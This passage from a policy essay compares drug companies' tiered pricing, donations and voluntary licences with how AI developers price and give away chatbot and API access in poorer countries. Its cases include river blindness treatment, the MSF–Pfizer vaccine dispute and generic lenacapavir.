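Abbott, which held the patents, announced a price of $650 a year for African and other very poor countries in 2001 and cut it to $500 in 2002. Moon and colleagues found that the price then stayed at $500 for seven years. In August 2009 the Clinton HIV/AIDS Initiative, which negotiates with generic makers, announced a copy at $470. Within weeks Abbott cut its price to $440.

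Countries outside the lowest tier had to bargain one by one. In 2006 Honduras paid $7,775, about six times as much as Brazil, although income per person in Honduras was a quarter of Brazil's. Brazil bought more and could credibly threaten a compulsory licence, a government order that lets other firms make a patented drug without the owner's consent. Under pressure from campaigners, Abbott offered 40 of the excluded countries the drug for $2,200 that year. It cut the price to $1,000 after Thailand issued a compulsory licence in January 2007. Abbott also retaliated by announcing that it would not introduce its new medicines in Thailand (Lexchin 2024, *Profits First, Health Second*).

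Promises to sell "at cost" need the same scrutiny. In 2001 Novartis offered its malaria drug Coartem to developing countries at what it called an at-cost price of $2.40 for an adult's treatment, and kept that price for five years. It cut the price to $1.80 when a generic became eligible for purchase with donor money, and to $1.50 after a rival combination appeared at $1.00. Unless the cost of making the drug happened to fall each time a competitor arrived, the original price was well above cost. Moon and colleagues conclude that outsiders must be able to verify an at-cost price and that it should follow changes in cost. This matters even more for AI, because the cost of serving a given model falls so fast that a price frozen for five years would soon be far above it.

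Gilead charged $84,000 for a course of sofosbuvir, a cure for hepatitis C, in the United States and $900 in Egypt, India and Pakistan. Even after this 99% discount, the price was well above the cost of production, which Bognar, Bychkovsky and Lopes (2016) estimate at $68 to $136 a course in *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs*. At the higher estimate, about 85% of the Egyptian price was margin, and Lexchin reports that generic makers could sell the drug profitably for $150 to $300. Egypt received Gilead's offer after refusing the company a patent, and treated 125,000 people in the first year. It later bought generics for as little as $4 a pill, compared with Gilead's $10. Brazil, which had no generics available, agreed to pay $9,425 a course.

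A buyer who looks only at the discount from the American price will think the offer is generous. A better test is to compare the price with what the product costs to make and with what poor people earn.

### Where tiers worked best

In two of the five cases, tiered prices were lower than anything competitors could offer. Both involved small markets.

The international committee that approved treatment programmes for drug-resistant tuberculosis authorised only 49,858 treatments from 2000 to 2008. Eli Lilly supplied two of the drugs at preferential prices and taught several generic firms how to make them. Capreomycin cost approved programmes $1.02 a vial in 2001. The price later rose to $4.00, still far below the $40.95 that buyers in rich countries paid, and the supplier expected to replace Lilly quoted $8.00. Cycloserine cost $0.14 a capsule from Lilly. Its price more than quadrupled after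 Lilly stopped making it in 2008, even though two generic makers had met the World Health Organization's quality standard. With so few patients, no new manufacturer could spread its costs as widely as Lilly had.

Liposomal amphotericin B treats visceral leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease that kills untreated patients, mostly in India and East Africa. Gilead at first sold it to developing countries at cost plus 10%, or $50 a vial. The price fell to $20 in 2006 and to $18 in 2009, when Gilead promised to adjust it every year in line with production costs and keep it at or below $20. The only company making a generic version charged $25 for leishmaniasis patients and $140 for others, while private buyers in Britain paid $153.

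Gilead discounted the drug for only one disease, so people with HIV who needed it for a deadly form of meningitis did not qualify. Restricting a discount to one use prevents leakage, but it also unintentionally excludes some people.

Judging from these two cases, tiered prices do the most good where no rival is likely to enter the market, as with a specialised model for a rare language or for a small country's health service. They do less in big markets where several companies compete.

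The tiers were often hard to justify. Bristol-Myers Squibb put southern Africa, which has the world's highest rates of HIV, in its second tier and charged $547 there for a drug that cost $412 in some countries with higher incomes and less HIV. Prices for some generics also differed by up to tenfold between poor countries, according to aidsmap's *Huge variations in price paid for same antiretroviral drug between low-income countries*. According to Lexchin, companies seldom explain how they assign countries to tiers, and they often leave out middle-income countries such as India and Brazil, even though many people there are very poor.

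For a long time, cancer drugs had hardly any tiered pricing. Bognar and colleagues note that seven widely used cancer drugs sold at similar prices across South-East Asia in 2011, even though income per person differed at least threefold between countries. One would expect this if companies were selling mainly to each country's well-off minority.

The data on tiered drug prices are good, but evidence on how many patients tiered pricing has helped is mostly missing. Lexchin describes a review of 53 price-reduction schemes that drug companies ran in the 2010s. The companies claimed success, but 94% of the evaluations were of low or very low quality. AI developers who want credit for their discounts should track from the start how many users the discounts bring in.

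### When a rich country demands the lower price

Reference pricing means that a government limits what it pays for a product to what other countries pay. A discount meant to help one country therefore reduces the seller's income in countries that use the discounted price as their reference.

In the earlier example, suppose the rich country passes a law that it will pay no more than the poor one. The company can withdraw from the poor country and earn $451 million, or charge $3.83 in both and earn $361 million. It withdraws, so the rich country still pays $10.50 and 80 million people in the poor country lose access. If the law covered only a tenth of the rich country's subscribers, the company would lose about $36 million on them but would stay in the poor country, where it earns $160 million. The harm therefore depends on how much of the rich market the law covers.

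Evidence on this comes from Europe, where many governments set drug prices this way. Maini and Pammolli (2023), in *Reference Pricing as a Deterrent to Entry*, used a statistical model of companies' launch decisions to estimate that reference pricing delayed new drugs by up to a year each in eight of Europe's poorer countries. They calculated that lump-sum payments of about €18 million per drug would remove the delays without abolishing the policy, by compensating companies for what a low price costs them elsewhere. In the example above, the equivalent payment would be $90 million a month.

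A buyer can also write such a link into a contract. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which buys vaccines for Latin America, insists on a "most favoured nation" clause requiring suppliers to give it their lowest price. GSK agreed to sell its pneumococcal vaccine to the poorest countries through Gavi for $7 a dose at first and $3.50 later. PAHO could not get the same price and at first refused to buy, but later accepted $14.85. Brazil negotiated $16, falling to $7 over eight years, while buyers in the United States paid $71. All these prices were above the estimated production cost of $1 to $3. GSK kept the markets separate partly by selling two-dose vials to some buyers and single-dose vials to others.

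The United States is now attempting the same thing on a larger scale. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to set "most favoured nation" targets for drug prices, based on the lowest price in comparable countries, adjusted for national income. *What Trump's Most-Favored-Nation Deal Means for Drug Prices* (Semuels, 2026) reports that 26 companies had signed deals by the end of August 2026. The terms are secret. Most of the promised cuts apply to Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, whose patients already pay little for drugs. One estimate put Medicaid's savings from the first 17 deals at $8.6 billion a year, but Thomas Hwang, one of the researchers behind it, expects the savings to fade as companies raise prices abroad. Britain has already agreed to pay more for some drugs.

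Medicare, the programme for older Americans, has a separate, compulsory scheme called the GLOBE model, which the federal agency CMS made final on 30 September 2026. It ties rebates on certain doctor-administered drugs to prices in 19 countries, including Canada, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. It starts on 1 January 2027 and will apply in areas with a quarter of the programme's patients (Grossi, 2026, *CMS Finalizes Mandatory GLOBE Model to Test Lower Part B Drug Costs*). Legal 500's *CMS Finalizes The GLOBE Model* (2026) puts projected savings at $440 million over seven years, down from $11.9 billion in the proposal, and says that as few as four manufacturers may be covered. PhRMA, the industry's trade body, sued a week after the model was made final, arguing that CMS has no power to set prices nationwide (Grossi, 2026, *PhRMA Sues to Block CMS Most Favored Nation Model for Part B*).

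The policy may already have kept drugs out of other countries. *Potential Impact of the MFN Model on Innovative Medicine* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, cites a Reuters count that drug launches in the European Union fell by 35% in the ten months after Trump's order. The drop fits the theory, but launches also vary for other reasons, and companies had a strong incentive to blame the order. In an industry survey described in EconoTimes' *Biopharma Survey Flags EU5 Launch Risks Under U.S. MFN Policy*, firms said they were considering delays, but the survey did not establish that they had withdrawn products on a large scale.

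The countries most directly at risk are the 19 in the reference group, which are rich or nearly so. Poor countries would suffer if the link were extended to more countries or if middle-income governments copied it. Think Global Health's *Executive Order to Lower U.S. Drug Prices Could Hurt the Poorest Countries* gives the example of a firm that fears having to match its Kenyan price in the United States or Brazil, so it stops selling in Kenya at that price.

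Voters in rich countries may be more tolerant of tiered prices than this policy implies. *Public support in the United States for global equity in vaccine pricing* (Chan, Datt and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2021 survey experiment in which 803 American adults set prices for a hypothetical pandemic vaccine. The most popular option charged poor countries lower prices, close to production cost, while letting the maker profit overall. For a cheap vaccine, 26% chose this option when given no further information, and 42% chose it after reading facts or arguments about it. For an expensive vaccine, 44% chose it with no further information. It did not win a majority in any of these cases, and respondents were not paying for the vaccines themselves.

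These American measures cover drugs, not AI subscriptions. But any large customer of an AI company could demand a clause like the Pan American one, and signing one with a rich buyer would make it hard for the developer to offer discounts in Malawi. The developer could refuse such clauses, or exempt low- and middle-income countries from them, and would lose little by doing so before it has any low prices to protect.

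### What AI companies charge

Consumer plans became cheaper in some poorer countries in 2025. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India in August of that year for 399 rupees a month, about $4.60. The plan has higher limits than the free tier but fewer features than the $20 ChatGPT Plus. It cost 75,000 rupiah, about $4.50, in Indonesia, and $8 in the United States when OpenAI extended it worldwide in January 2026. Google AI Plus started in Indonesia at 75,000 rupiah, reached India in December 2025 at 399 rupees, and cost $7.99 in the United States a month later. Anthropic had no counterpart in early 2026, when its cheapest individual subscription, Claude Pro, cost $20 a month. These are launch prices, and companies revise them often.

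The table compares the prices with average annual incomes, rounded to $80,000 for the United States, $4,900 for Indonesia and $2,600 for India.

| Plan and country | Monthly price | Yearly cost as a share of income per person |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Go, United States | $8 | 0.1% |
| ChatGPT Go, Indonesia | About $4.50 | 1.1% |
| ChatGPT Go, India | About $4.60 | 2.1% |
| Any $20 plan, India | $20 | 9% |

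ChatGPT Go cost a little over half as much in India as in the United States, but the average income in India was about a thirtieth of the American average, so a subscription took roughly 18 times as large a share of the average income there. To make the burden equal, OpenAI would have had to charge Indians about 26 cents a month, which may well be less than it costs to serve an active user. Pricing alone therefore cannot equalize the burden, and a developer also has to decide what to give the poorest people for free.

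Under the more modest target that the United Nations' Broadband Commission set for internet access, a basic connection should cost less than 2% of monthly income per person. In India, Go cost about that share of income, on top of the price of the connection. In a country at the upper edge of the low-income group, where income per person is about $1,100 a year, the Indian price would be 5% of income.

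Average incomes also hide differences within a country. Moon and colleagues describe other ways to judge affordability, such as counting how many days a government employee would have to work to cover the price, or how many people the purchase would push below the poverty line. On either test, a $4.60 plan is more affordable for a software engineer in Bangalore than for a farm labourer in Bihar. OpenAI's price is consistent with selling to the engineer and a broad urban middle class.

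People in India and Indonesia paid almost the same price, although Indonesians earn nearly twice as much on average, and Google's prices matched OpenAI's exactly in both local currencies. Competition seems to explain those prices better than any formula based on income. Abbott's price for HIV drugs also moved when a competitor's did. Competition helps Indians and Indonesians, but a smaller country where only one company tries to win customers can't count on it to lower prices.

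Only the cheap plans had lower prices in poorer countries. ChatGPT Plus cost 1,999 rupees in India when ChatGPT Go arrived, slightly more than its American price at the exchange rate of the time. Poorer countries got a cheaper product rather than a lower price on the same one. This is a common commercial technique, because a weaker version attracts customers who are short of money without tempting those who need the full one.

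In early 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published their API prices in dollars per token, with no lower tiers for poorer countries, so a clinic's software supplier in Nairobi faced the same prices as a bank in London. Models break text in some languages into more tokens, so users of those languages pay more for the same text. The discounts have gone to individuals in big markets, while clinics and ministries that could serve many more people have paid full price.

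Large buyers can negotiate prices below the list price. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to United States federal agencies for $1 for the first year. Both had a sensible commercial reason, since they wanted the American government as a customer. But one of the world's richest buyers paid almost nothing, much as Brazil's size and bargaining power got it a lower price than Honduras. A developer that publishes its country tiers and the criteria behind them would find it harder to drift into charging powerful buyers less than poorer ones.

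### What keeps a low price from leaking

Customs checks can't stop people from buying a digital service at another country's price, but the seller knows more about each buyer than a drug company does. It can require a local bank card or payment account, check the phone number and watch where the account is used. OpenAI sold Go in India through UPI, an Indian instant-payment system that most foreigners cannot easily use. Location is harder to verify for people who travel or live abroad, and a virtual private network can disguise it. In 2024 YouTube cancelled some Premium subscriptions whose buyers had signed up under a false country to get a lower price, but enforcement like this also catches honest migrants.

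The size of the price gap matters as much as the checks. Few Americans would go to much trouble to save $3.40 a month on Go, but they might to save $17 on Plus, so a developer that cut Plus from $20 to $3 in poor countries would have to police it more strictly. Usage caps also help, because they keep several people from sharing one cheap account. In the earlier example, a company could lose several million subscribers in rich countries to cheap foreign accounts and still profit from low prices abroad. So for consumer plans, fear of leakage is a weak reason to charge the same everywhere.

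Resale is a strong objection to tiered pricing for the API. A single company in a low-price country could buy tokens in bulk and resell them through an application with customers in New York, so a handful of resellers could do as much damage as 21 million individuals. This is probably the main reason developers have not tiered API prices, but they could limit resale by restricting who gets the lower price. Gilead limited its low price for amphotericin B to one disease and one group of buyers. A developer could similarly offer a lower rate to named institutions, such as ministries, public hospitals and universities in low- and middle-income countries, on condition that they serve users in their own country. It could check compliance using traffic data it already holds. Local start-ups would be harder to include because they are the firms most likely to want customers abroad. A developer could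 give them the low rate up to a monthly limit that would cover a home market but not a foreign one.

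## Giving access away

Some people cannot pay even the marginal cost. In the earlier example, 160 million people in the poor country would pay the $1 a month that it costs to serve them, and another 40 million would use the service only if it were free. Making it free for everyone would cost the company $200 million a month, or $5 for each person added, because the 160 million would stop paying too. Making it free for only the 40 million would cost $40 million a month. The company could therefore spend nearly $4 a month on identifying each of the 40 million and still spend less than it would by making the service free for everyone.

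Drug companies have tried both methods. Some screen patients one by one, while Merck has given a drug to whole villages since 1987.

### Merck's open-ended promise

Black flies that breed in rivers spread the parasitic worm that causes river blindness. Merck's drug ivermectin, which it donates as Mectizan, kills the worm's larvae but not the adults, which live for about ten years. A village therefore needs treatment at least once a year for many years, and a donation lasting only two or three would have achieved little. Merck had suggested a price of $1.50 a treatment, according to *Financial and Economic Costs of the Elimination and Eradication of Onchocerciasis*, but in 1987 it decided to give the drug away, "as much as needed, for as long as needed".

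Merck then asked several United Nations and development agencies to help distribute the drug, but none came forward, according to *Growth, Challenges, and Solutions over 25 Years of Mectizan* (Lawrence, Sodahlon and colleagues, 2015). The company set up the Mectizan Donation Program, where Lawrence, Sodahlon and their two colleagues worked, and a committee of outside experts to oversee it. Health ministries apply each year for the tablets they need. Half of the committee's eight members in 2025 came from Mali, Togo, Nigeria and India, where people still need the drug. Their expertise matters for safety as well as fairness, because the drug can cause serious neurological reactions in people heavily infected with another worm, found in Central Africa.

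Charities began mass distribution in 1989, first in Mali and Nigeria, and let village volunteers give out the tablets. *Empowering communities in combating river blindness and the role of NGOs* records that some of the organisations involved were nervous about using volunteers, but that more people took the drug. In 1995 the World Health Organization, the World Bank, governments and charities founded the African Programme for Onchocerciasis Control (onchocerciasis is the medical term for river blindness). Two years later it adopted the volunteers' method everywhere, so each community now decides how, when and by whom its members are treated. Surveyors chose the areas by feeling for worm nodules under people's skin in sample villages, and nobody had to prove that they were poor or even infected.

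Merck also changed the product to suit the volunteers. The dose depends on body weight, but scales were expensive and worked badly on dusty, uneven ground. Researchers showed that height could be used instead, and volunteers now measure it with a marked pole. Merck replaced foil strips of 6 mg tablets, which volunteers had to split, with bottles of 500 smaller tablets. It also retested the drug and extended its shelf life from two years to three.

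Merck donated 170,000 treatments in 1988, and its total passed five billion in 2025, according to the Mectizan Donation Program's *2025 Annual Highlights* (2026). In 14 countries, 53 million people no longer need treatment for river blindness. Colombia, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico and Niger have stopped transmission, but the World Health Organization was aiming for eight countries by 2025. The Mectizan Donation Program (2026) reported last summer that transmission continued among the Yanomami, an Amazonian people who live on both sides of the border between Brazil and Venezuela.

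### Who paid for delivery

*African Programme for Onchocerciasis Control 1995–2015* (Coffeng, Stolk and colleagues, 2013) estimates that organising treatment in 16 African countries cost $257 million from 1995 to 2010. Donor countries paid about $175 million through the World Bank, and African governments and charities paid the rest. The total, which excludes the drug and government salaries, comes to about 50 cents for each of roughly 500 million treatments, a third of the price Merck had once suggested for the tablets.

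Using a computer model of the disease, Coffeng and colleagues estimated that the treatments saved 8.2 million years of healthy life, with a plausible range of 6.0 to 9.8 million, at a cost of about $31 for each year saved. Several of the researchers worked for the African programme, and they had to assume that infection would have stayed at its original level without treatment. But even if the true gain were half as large, few health programmes would be as cost-effective.

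Village volunteers also contributed unpaid work, which *Valuing the Unpaid Contribution of Community Health Volunteers* puts at $60 million to $90 million between 1997 and 2015, or up to 19% of what the programme spent. In Uganda, a treatment cost 17 cents if the time of volunteers and government staff is left out and 78 cents if it is counted, according to a study cited in *Economic evaluations of onchocerciasis interventions*.

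Merck's promise covered the tablets but not their delivery, and this became a serious weakness in 2025. The United States froze $114.5 million that Congress had approved for neglected tropical diseases, infections that mostly affect very poor people. In June, Michigan Public (2025) reported campaigners' warnings that nearly $1 billion of medicines donated by several companies could expire or go undelivered. In Mali, the United States had paid for roughly 90% of the work on these diseases, according to a December report by Michigan Public (2025). Approvals of Mectizan fell by 14% that year. Part of the fall came from postponed paperwork and districts that no longer need the drug. But Angola and Mozambique suspended their applications for lack of funds, and Ghana, Tanzania and Togo cut treatment from two rounds a year to one.

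Countries also have no obvious way to take over from the donors. Wuresah, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Implications of global health funding patterns*, found that donations of worm medicines had reached huge numbers of people without leading governments to buy the drugs themselves. A better pill, which combines ivermectin with a second drug, is now close to use, and its maker may not donate it. These medicines have no equivalent of Gavi, which subsidises and pools purchases of vaccines.

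### Narrower gifts

Glaxo Wellcome was much more cautious with Malarone, a new malaria drug that cost $39 a course, according to the magazine Down To Earth. *A public-private partnership for malaria control* (Oyediran, Ddumba and colleagues, 2002) describes the company's 1996 offer of up to a million free courses a year. The company tested the scheme at eight sites in Kenya and Uganda from 1999 to 2001. To qualify, patients had to have a confirmed infection that the standard drugs had failed to cure, and staff watched them take the tablets. Hospitals diagnosed malaria in about 161,000 people during the pilot, and 1,101 of them received Malarone. The strict rules were meant to prevent misuse, but they excluded more than 99% of patients, and the programme ended with the pilot.

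Screening worked better for Glivec, a Novartis drug that turned a form of leukaemia into a disease people can live with. Since 2001 a charity, the Max Foundation, has checked doctors' applications for individual patients. Patients must have the right diagnosis, no insurance and no means to pay, and live in a country that covers little of the cost. Novartis insisted on these checks partly because it feared that doctors would try the drug on other cancers. More than 75,000 people in over 75 countries have received the drug, according to *A pharmacovigilance system for treatment access and medical donation programs*, though they must pay for their own diagnosis and travel. Individual screening makes sense when there are few patients, each course of treatment is valuable and a specialist has to see the patients anyway.

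Novartis also used free Glivec to bargain. In January 2008 it offered the drug at no charge to every patient in Thailand's main public insurance scheme, on condition that the government did not issue a compulsory licence for it, according to *Policies and Programs to Facilitate Access to Targeted Cancer Therapies in Thailand*. Thai patients got the medicine, and Novartis kept its monopoly. A government offered a gift on such terms has to judge what it is giving up in return.

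Rwanda got better terms from Merck for a vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Merck donated two million doses over three years and agreed in advance to sell at a discount afterwards, according to *A guide to global access to HPV vaccination to all women*. The government therefore knew before vaccinations began that it would not have to pay full price in the fourth year.

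### The vaccine that Médecins Sans Frontières refused

In October 2016 Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) turned down a million free doses of Pfizer's vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. Business Insider's *Why Doctors Without Borders is turning down a million free pneumonia vaccines* reported that Pfizer had offered to send 100,000 of them immediately. Pneumonia was killing nearly a million children a year, so MSF needed strong reasons to refuse.

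MSF had been in dispute for seven years with Pfizer and GSK, the only manufacturers, because it wanted to buy at their lowest price. *Ensuring access to affordable, timely vaccines in emergencies* (Elder, Saitta and colleagues, 2019) gives MSF's account. In 2013 the charity paid about $7 a dose in a refugee camp in South Sudan, and because of the expense it vaccinated children only up to the age of two instead of five. In 2014 it made an exception to its policy and accepted free doses, after both companies assured it that they would work on a lasting solution. They had not found one when the donation ended. In May 2016 MSF had to buy Pfizer's vaccine from pharmacies in Greece for up to $68.10 a dose, about 20 times the lowest price in the world.

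In *There is no such a thing as "free" vaccines* (2016), Jason Cone, who ran MSF in the United States, gave the charity's reasons. He wrote that donors often restrict which patients and places may benefit, which can delay an emergency campaign. A company can also end a donation whenever it likes. Uganda was short of Diflucan, a drug for a dangerous form of meningitis, although Pfizer had promised to donate it. Free doses take away customers that a new manufacturer would need. Companies can also use their gifts to defend high prices for everyone else, including countries such as Jordan and Thailand that could not afford the vaccine.

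Pfizer replied that it "strongly disagrees" and that donations "play a crucial role in addressing humanitarian crises", and it repeated the offer (Mukherjee, 2016, *Why Doctors Without Borders Is Rejecting 1 Million Free Vaccines From Pfizer*).

Better contracts could deal with Cone's first two objections, since Merck's donation has few restrictions and has lasted nearly 40 years. The point about competition is sound, but Stevens and Huys (2017), in *Innovative Approaches to Increase Access to Medicines in Developing Countries*, note that a very low tiered price can also discourage rivals. MSF was asking for $5 a child, or $1.67 a dose, which would have been hard for a newcomer to beat. The last objection is the hardest to answer, because free doses for refugees did not help families in Jordan.

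A month after the refusal, Pfizer (2016) announced that aid groups could buy the vaccine for emergencies at its lowest price, then about $3 a dose, and that it would give the first year's proceeds to humanitarian organisations. It later signed a supply agreement with MSF that ran to the end of 2020. The refusal probably helped, but it was not the only pressure on Pfizer. GSK had already cut its price in September, and more than 416,000 people had signed a petition, according to MSF (2016).

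In 2017 MSF and three partners set up a scheme through which aid groups could order at that price. By April 2019 it had supplied 764,665 doses, fewer than the million MSF had refused from Pfizer. The doses supplied would have cost about $2.3 million at $3.05 each. Pfizer's gift was worth perhaps $3 million at the price it offered a month later, and $68 million at the Greek pharmacy price. The companies still excluded governments, even in emergencies.

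A cheaper rival vaccine arrived in 2020, when the Serum Institute of India agreed to sell ten million doses a year to poorer countries for ten years at $2 each. Gavi (2020) credits a fund through which donors had guaranteed to buy such vaccines. The vaccine had taken more than a decade to develop, with money from the Gates Foundation, so it did not result from MSF's refusal. But the guarantee worked by assuring a new manufacturer of customers, which supports Cone's argument that giving vaccines away can keep new manufacturers out.

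### What AI companies give away

AI companies' gifts range from chatbots that anyone can use to credits for a few selected laboratories. The table compares six of them.

| Gift | Who chooses the recipients | How long it lasts | What people get | What else pays for it | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free tier of ChatGPT | OpenAI chooses the countries; anyone there can sign up | No end date and no guarantee | A weaker model or tight limits | Chats may help train models unless users opt out; adverts in some countries | OpenAI can lower the limits at any time |
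| ChatGPT Go in India, from November 2025 | Anyone who signed up during the promotion | 12 months | The cheapest paid plan | Hoped-for subscriptions | It renews at the normal price unless the user cancels |
| Google AI Pro in India, from October 2025 | Google and the phone company Jio, among customers on its 5G plans | 18 months | Google's best widely available model | Hoped-for subscriptions, and customers for Jio | Users pay or return to the free tier |
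| Estonia's school programme, from September 2025 | The government, starting with two school years | As long as the contract | A version of ChatGPT for education | The state and private sponsors | The government renews, or pupils lose it |
| Anthropic's credits for scientists, from May 2025 | Anthropic, from applications | Up to six months | Up to $20,000 of API use | Nothing directly | Laboratories pay the list price |
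| Horizon 1000, from January 2026 | OpenAI and the Gates Foundation, with African governments | Until 2028 | AI tools for 1,000 clinics, starting in Rwanda | $50 million in money, technology and support | Governments or new donors must take over |

The free tiers reach by far the most people. Altman and Pachocki hope that everyone can use AI "as much as they need", which resembles the first half of Merck's promise, but none of these offers commits to providing access "for as long as needed", as Merck did. A free tier that depends on adverts is also likely to have lower limits in poor countries such as Malawi, or to arrive there later, because an advertiser will pay far more to reach a shopper in Chicago than one in Lilongwe.

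The free years offered in India resemble a marketing campaign more than a donation. OpenAI and Google made their offers within days of each other, in a market with hundreds of millions of potential subscribers, and Go users had to register a payment method. Many students and office workers benefited greatly for free, but few farm labourers did, and no company has had the same commercial reason to make such an offer in Burundi. Google's free year for university students, launched in August 2025, began in the United States, Japan, South Korea, Indonesia and Brazil, three of which are rich.

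The free years may also have the effect on rivals that Cone feared. An Indian start-up that wants to charge 200 rupees for an assistant in Marathi must compete with two of the world's strongest companies, which charge nothing. If the start-up closes and the free plans then end, customers will have less choice than before. Jio valued its offer at 35,100 rupees, or about $400 a person, but that was the retail price of something most recipients would never have bought. As Pfizer's million doses show, such a valuation can be far from the price a company is willing to accept.

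Estonia's programme is different because a government decides who gets access and can plan for the end of the contract. But Estonia is a rich country with a capable education ministry, and public money pays for part of the licence. A poorer government could get similar terms only if the developer charged less or a donor paid. Government control is also risky, because a ministry that hands out accounts may favour its supporters or ask to see what pupils write.

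Credits suit experiments, because a laboratory that finishes its project in six months loses nothing when they expire. They are risky for a clinic. If a charity builds a tool for midwives with $20,000 of free credits and the midwives come to rely on it, the charity must pay the full API price or withdraw the tool when the credits run out. Horizon 1000 lasts longer and includes support as well as software, but Rwanda's health ministry will need to know well before 2028 what the tools will cost afterwards.

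### When a gift beats a low price

A gift makes most sense for people who can't pay the marginal cost, or whose payments would cost more to collect than they are worth. This group includes a rural clinic with no bank card and a budget for little more than salaries, but not a bank in Nairobi. A ministry that can budget for a service is usually better off with a low price and a contract, because a paying customer has rights that a recipient of charity lacks. For example, MSF's agreement with Pfizer guaranteed supply for several years, which no earlier donation had done.

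A developer should also check whether anyone else would serve the same people. Merck's gift displaced nobody, since no company was competing to sell river blindness drugs to remote villages. An AI service for health workers in a language with few speakers is in a similar position. But a free general chatbot could displace local firms in a market like India's. There a developer would do better to charge a modest price, or to give free access only to public clinics and schools, where those firms are less likely to be looking for customers.

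A developer can keep selection costs down by choosing places instead of people. It could offer free access to every public clinic in a district, much as surveyors picked whole villages for ivermectin, rather than ask each patient for proof of income. An outside committee, with members from the countries concerned, should decide which districts come first. Otherwise the developer will be tempted to prefer those where it hopes to sell something later. For the same reason, it should not ask in return for patients' data or a government's promise to buy its other products.

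Free access must also last as long as the recipient needs it, or end in a way the recipient can cope with. Rwanda's vaccine agreement is a good model because it set a fixed free period and, from the start, the price that would follow. For an AI service, that price should fall with the developer's costs, and the recipient should get new models as they replace old ones. Someone, preferably more than one donor, has to pay for phones, training and repairs throughout. A developer that supplies only the free model is as exposed to another donor's withdrawal as Merck was in 2025.

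Merck could afford to promise an unlimited quantity because the need was limited by the number of people at risk, each of whom needed one or two treatments a year. Demand for computing power has no such limit, so an AI developer has to set one by specifying the use it will cover. For instance, it could promise to answer every medical question from public clinics in low-income countries. If, to take invented numbers, 100,000 clinics each saw 50 patients a day and each consultation cost one cent to serve, the bill would be about $18 million a year. A company can estimate and budget for such a promise, and outsiders can check whether the clinics are getting what it offered.

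## Letting others supply it through licences and open models

A low price or a gift leaves the developer as the only supplier, so users still depend on its capacity and goodwill. Drug companies can instead grant voluntary licences, which let other firms make and sell a patented product, usually in a list of poorer countries. Competition between those firms can push prices down further than tiered pricing does, as it did for HIV drugs.

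### How a voluntary licence works

The most contested term is the territory, the list of countries where the licensees may sell. Companies readily include the poorest countries, where they earn little, and tend to leave out middle-income countries with many paying customers. ViiV Healthcare's licence for cabotegravir, a long-acting HIV injection, covers 133 countries, including every low-income and lower-middle-income country, all of sub-Saharan Africa, and places where ViiV holds no patent.

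A licence also sets a royalty, the share of sales that licensees pay the patent holder, which is often zero in the poorest countries. In 2025 ViiV let licensees sell to private buyers in ten countries where it collects royalties, including Egypt, India and Vietnam. Licences usually require a strict regulator to approve the drugs. The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives "tentative" approval to generic HIV drugs for poor countries, which confirms that a drug meets American standards but keeps it off the American market while the patent lasts. Many licences also restrict exports, to prevent drugs from leaking into countries the licence does not cover.

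A patent seldom describes everything a factory needs to know, so some agreements add technology transfer, in which the owner or a partner teaches the manufacturer how to make the product. Such transfers are slow. The World Health Organization and the Medicines Patent Pool ran a transfer programme for mRNA vaccines, the type Pfizer and Moderna made against COVID-19. They trained 13 manufacturers in low- and middle-income countries, but by the end of 2025 only three, in South Africa, Argentina and India, had completed the transfer.

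Unitaid, a global health agency, created the Medicines Patent Pool in 2010. A patent holder signs one agreement with the Pool, which then offers sublicences to qualified manufacturers. By the end of 2025 the Pool had dealt with 22 patent holders and 93 manufacturers and other partners. Separate deals between each patent holder and each partner would have required 2,046 contracts instead of 115. The Pool also makes it easier to combine several companies' drugs in one pill. A children's HIV tablet that contains three drugs and dissolves in water reached 47 countries within two years.

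### What the Pool has achieved

The Medicines Patent Pool's licensees had supplied 62 billion doses by the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The most important licence, which ViiV granted in 2014, covers the HIV drug dolutegravir. The Pool reports that about 26 million people in 129 countries now have access to a treatment it made possible.

The annual report estimates that the licensed products prevented 2.2 million deaths and provided 168 million patient-years of treatment, compared with a world in which patients had no access to them. Compared with a world without the licences, the estimates fall to 62,000 deaths prevented and 6.7 million patient-years, about 3% of the deaths and 4% of the treatment. Many patients would probably have received the drugs anyway, for example because their country had no patent on them or because the company would have licensed generic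 makers directly.

The smaller figure measures additionality, the part of a result that would not have happened without the programme. It is the fairer figure, and still impressive for an organisation with fewer than 50 staff. The Pool also estimates that its licences saved buyers $2.6 billion. Both figures come from the Pool's own models. An AI developer that reported how many times people had downloaded its model would be giving a figure of the larger kind, because many of those people could have downloaded a rival's model instead.

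### Lenacapavir

Gilead's lenacapavir, injected twice a year, is nearly 100% effective at preventing HIV. Its American list price is $28,218 a year, according to ABC News' *Approval of cheap version of HIV-prevention shot raises hopes in low-income countries* (2026). In October 2024, eight months before the FDA approved the drug for prevention, Gilead gave six generic manufacturers royalty-free licences to sell it in 120 countries. It licensed them directly, although it had licensed earlier HIV drugs to the Medicines Patent Pool.

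A year later, the Clinton Foundation, the Gates Foundation and others announced that generic lenacapavir would cost about $40 a year in those countries by 2027 (Radar Africa, *Landmark deal slashes lenacapavir price to $40 for 120 countries*). That is the same price as daily preventive pills, and about a seven-hundredth of what lenacapavir costs in America.

The first generic version of lenacapavir, an HIV prevention drug, arrived slightly ahead of schedule. The FDA approved it, made by the Indian company Dr. Reddy's, 16 months after the original. The head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative contrasted this with the usual wait of a decade (Cullinan, 2026, *FDA Approves First Generic Of HIV Prevention Drug, Lenacapavir*). The first doses reached Zambia in late November, with deliveries to follow in Uganda within days and in Zimbabwe in early 2027 (The Global Fund, 2026, *First Deliveries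 of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries*).

This speed depended on the licence and also on money and technical help that Unitaid, the Clinton initiative and Wits RHI, a South African research institute, gave Dr. Reddy's. The FDA had not yet approved a version from any of the other five licensees, so for now the $40 price depends on an agreement with donors, with little competition to keep it low.

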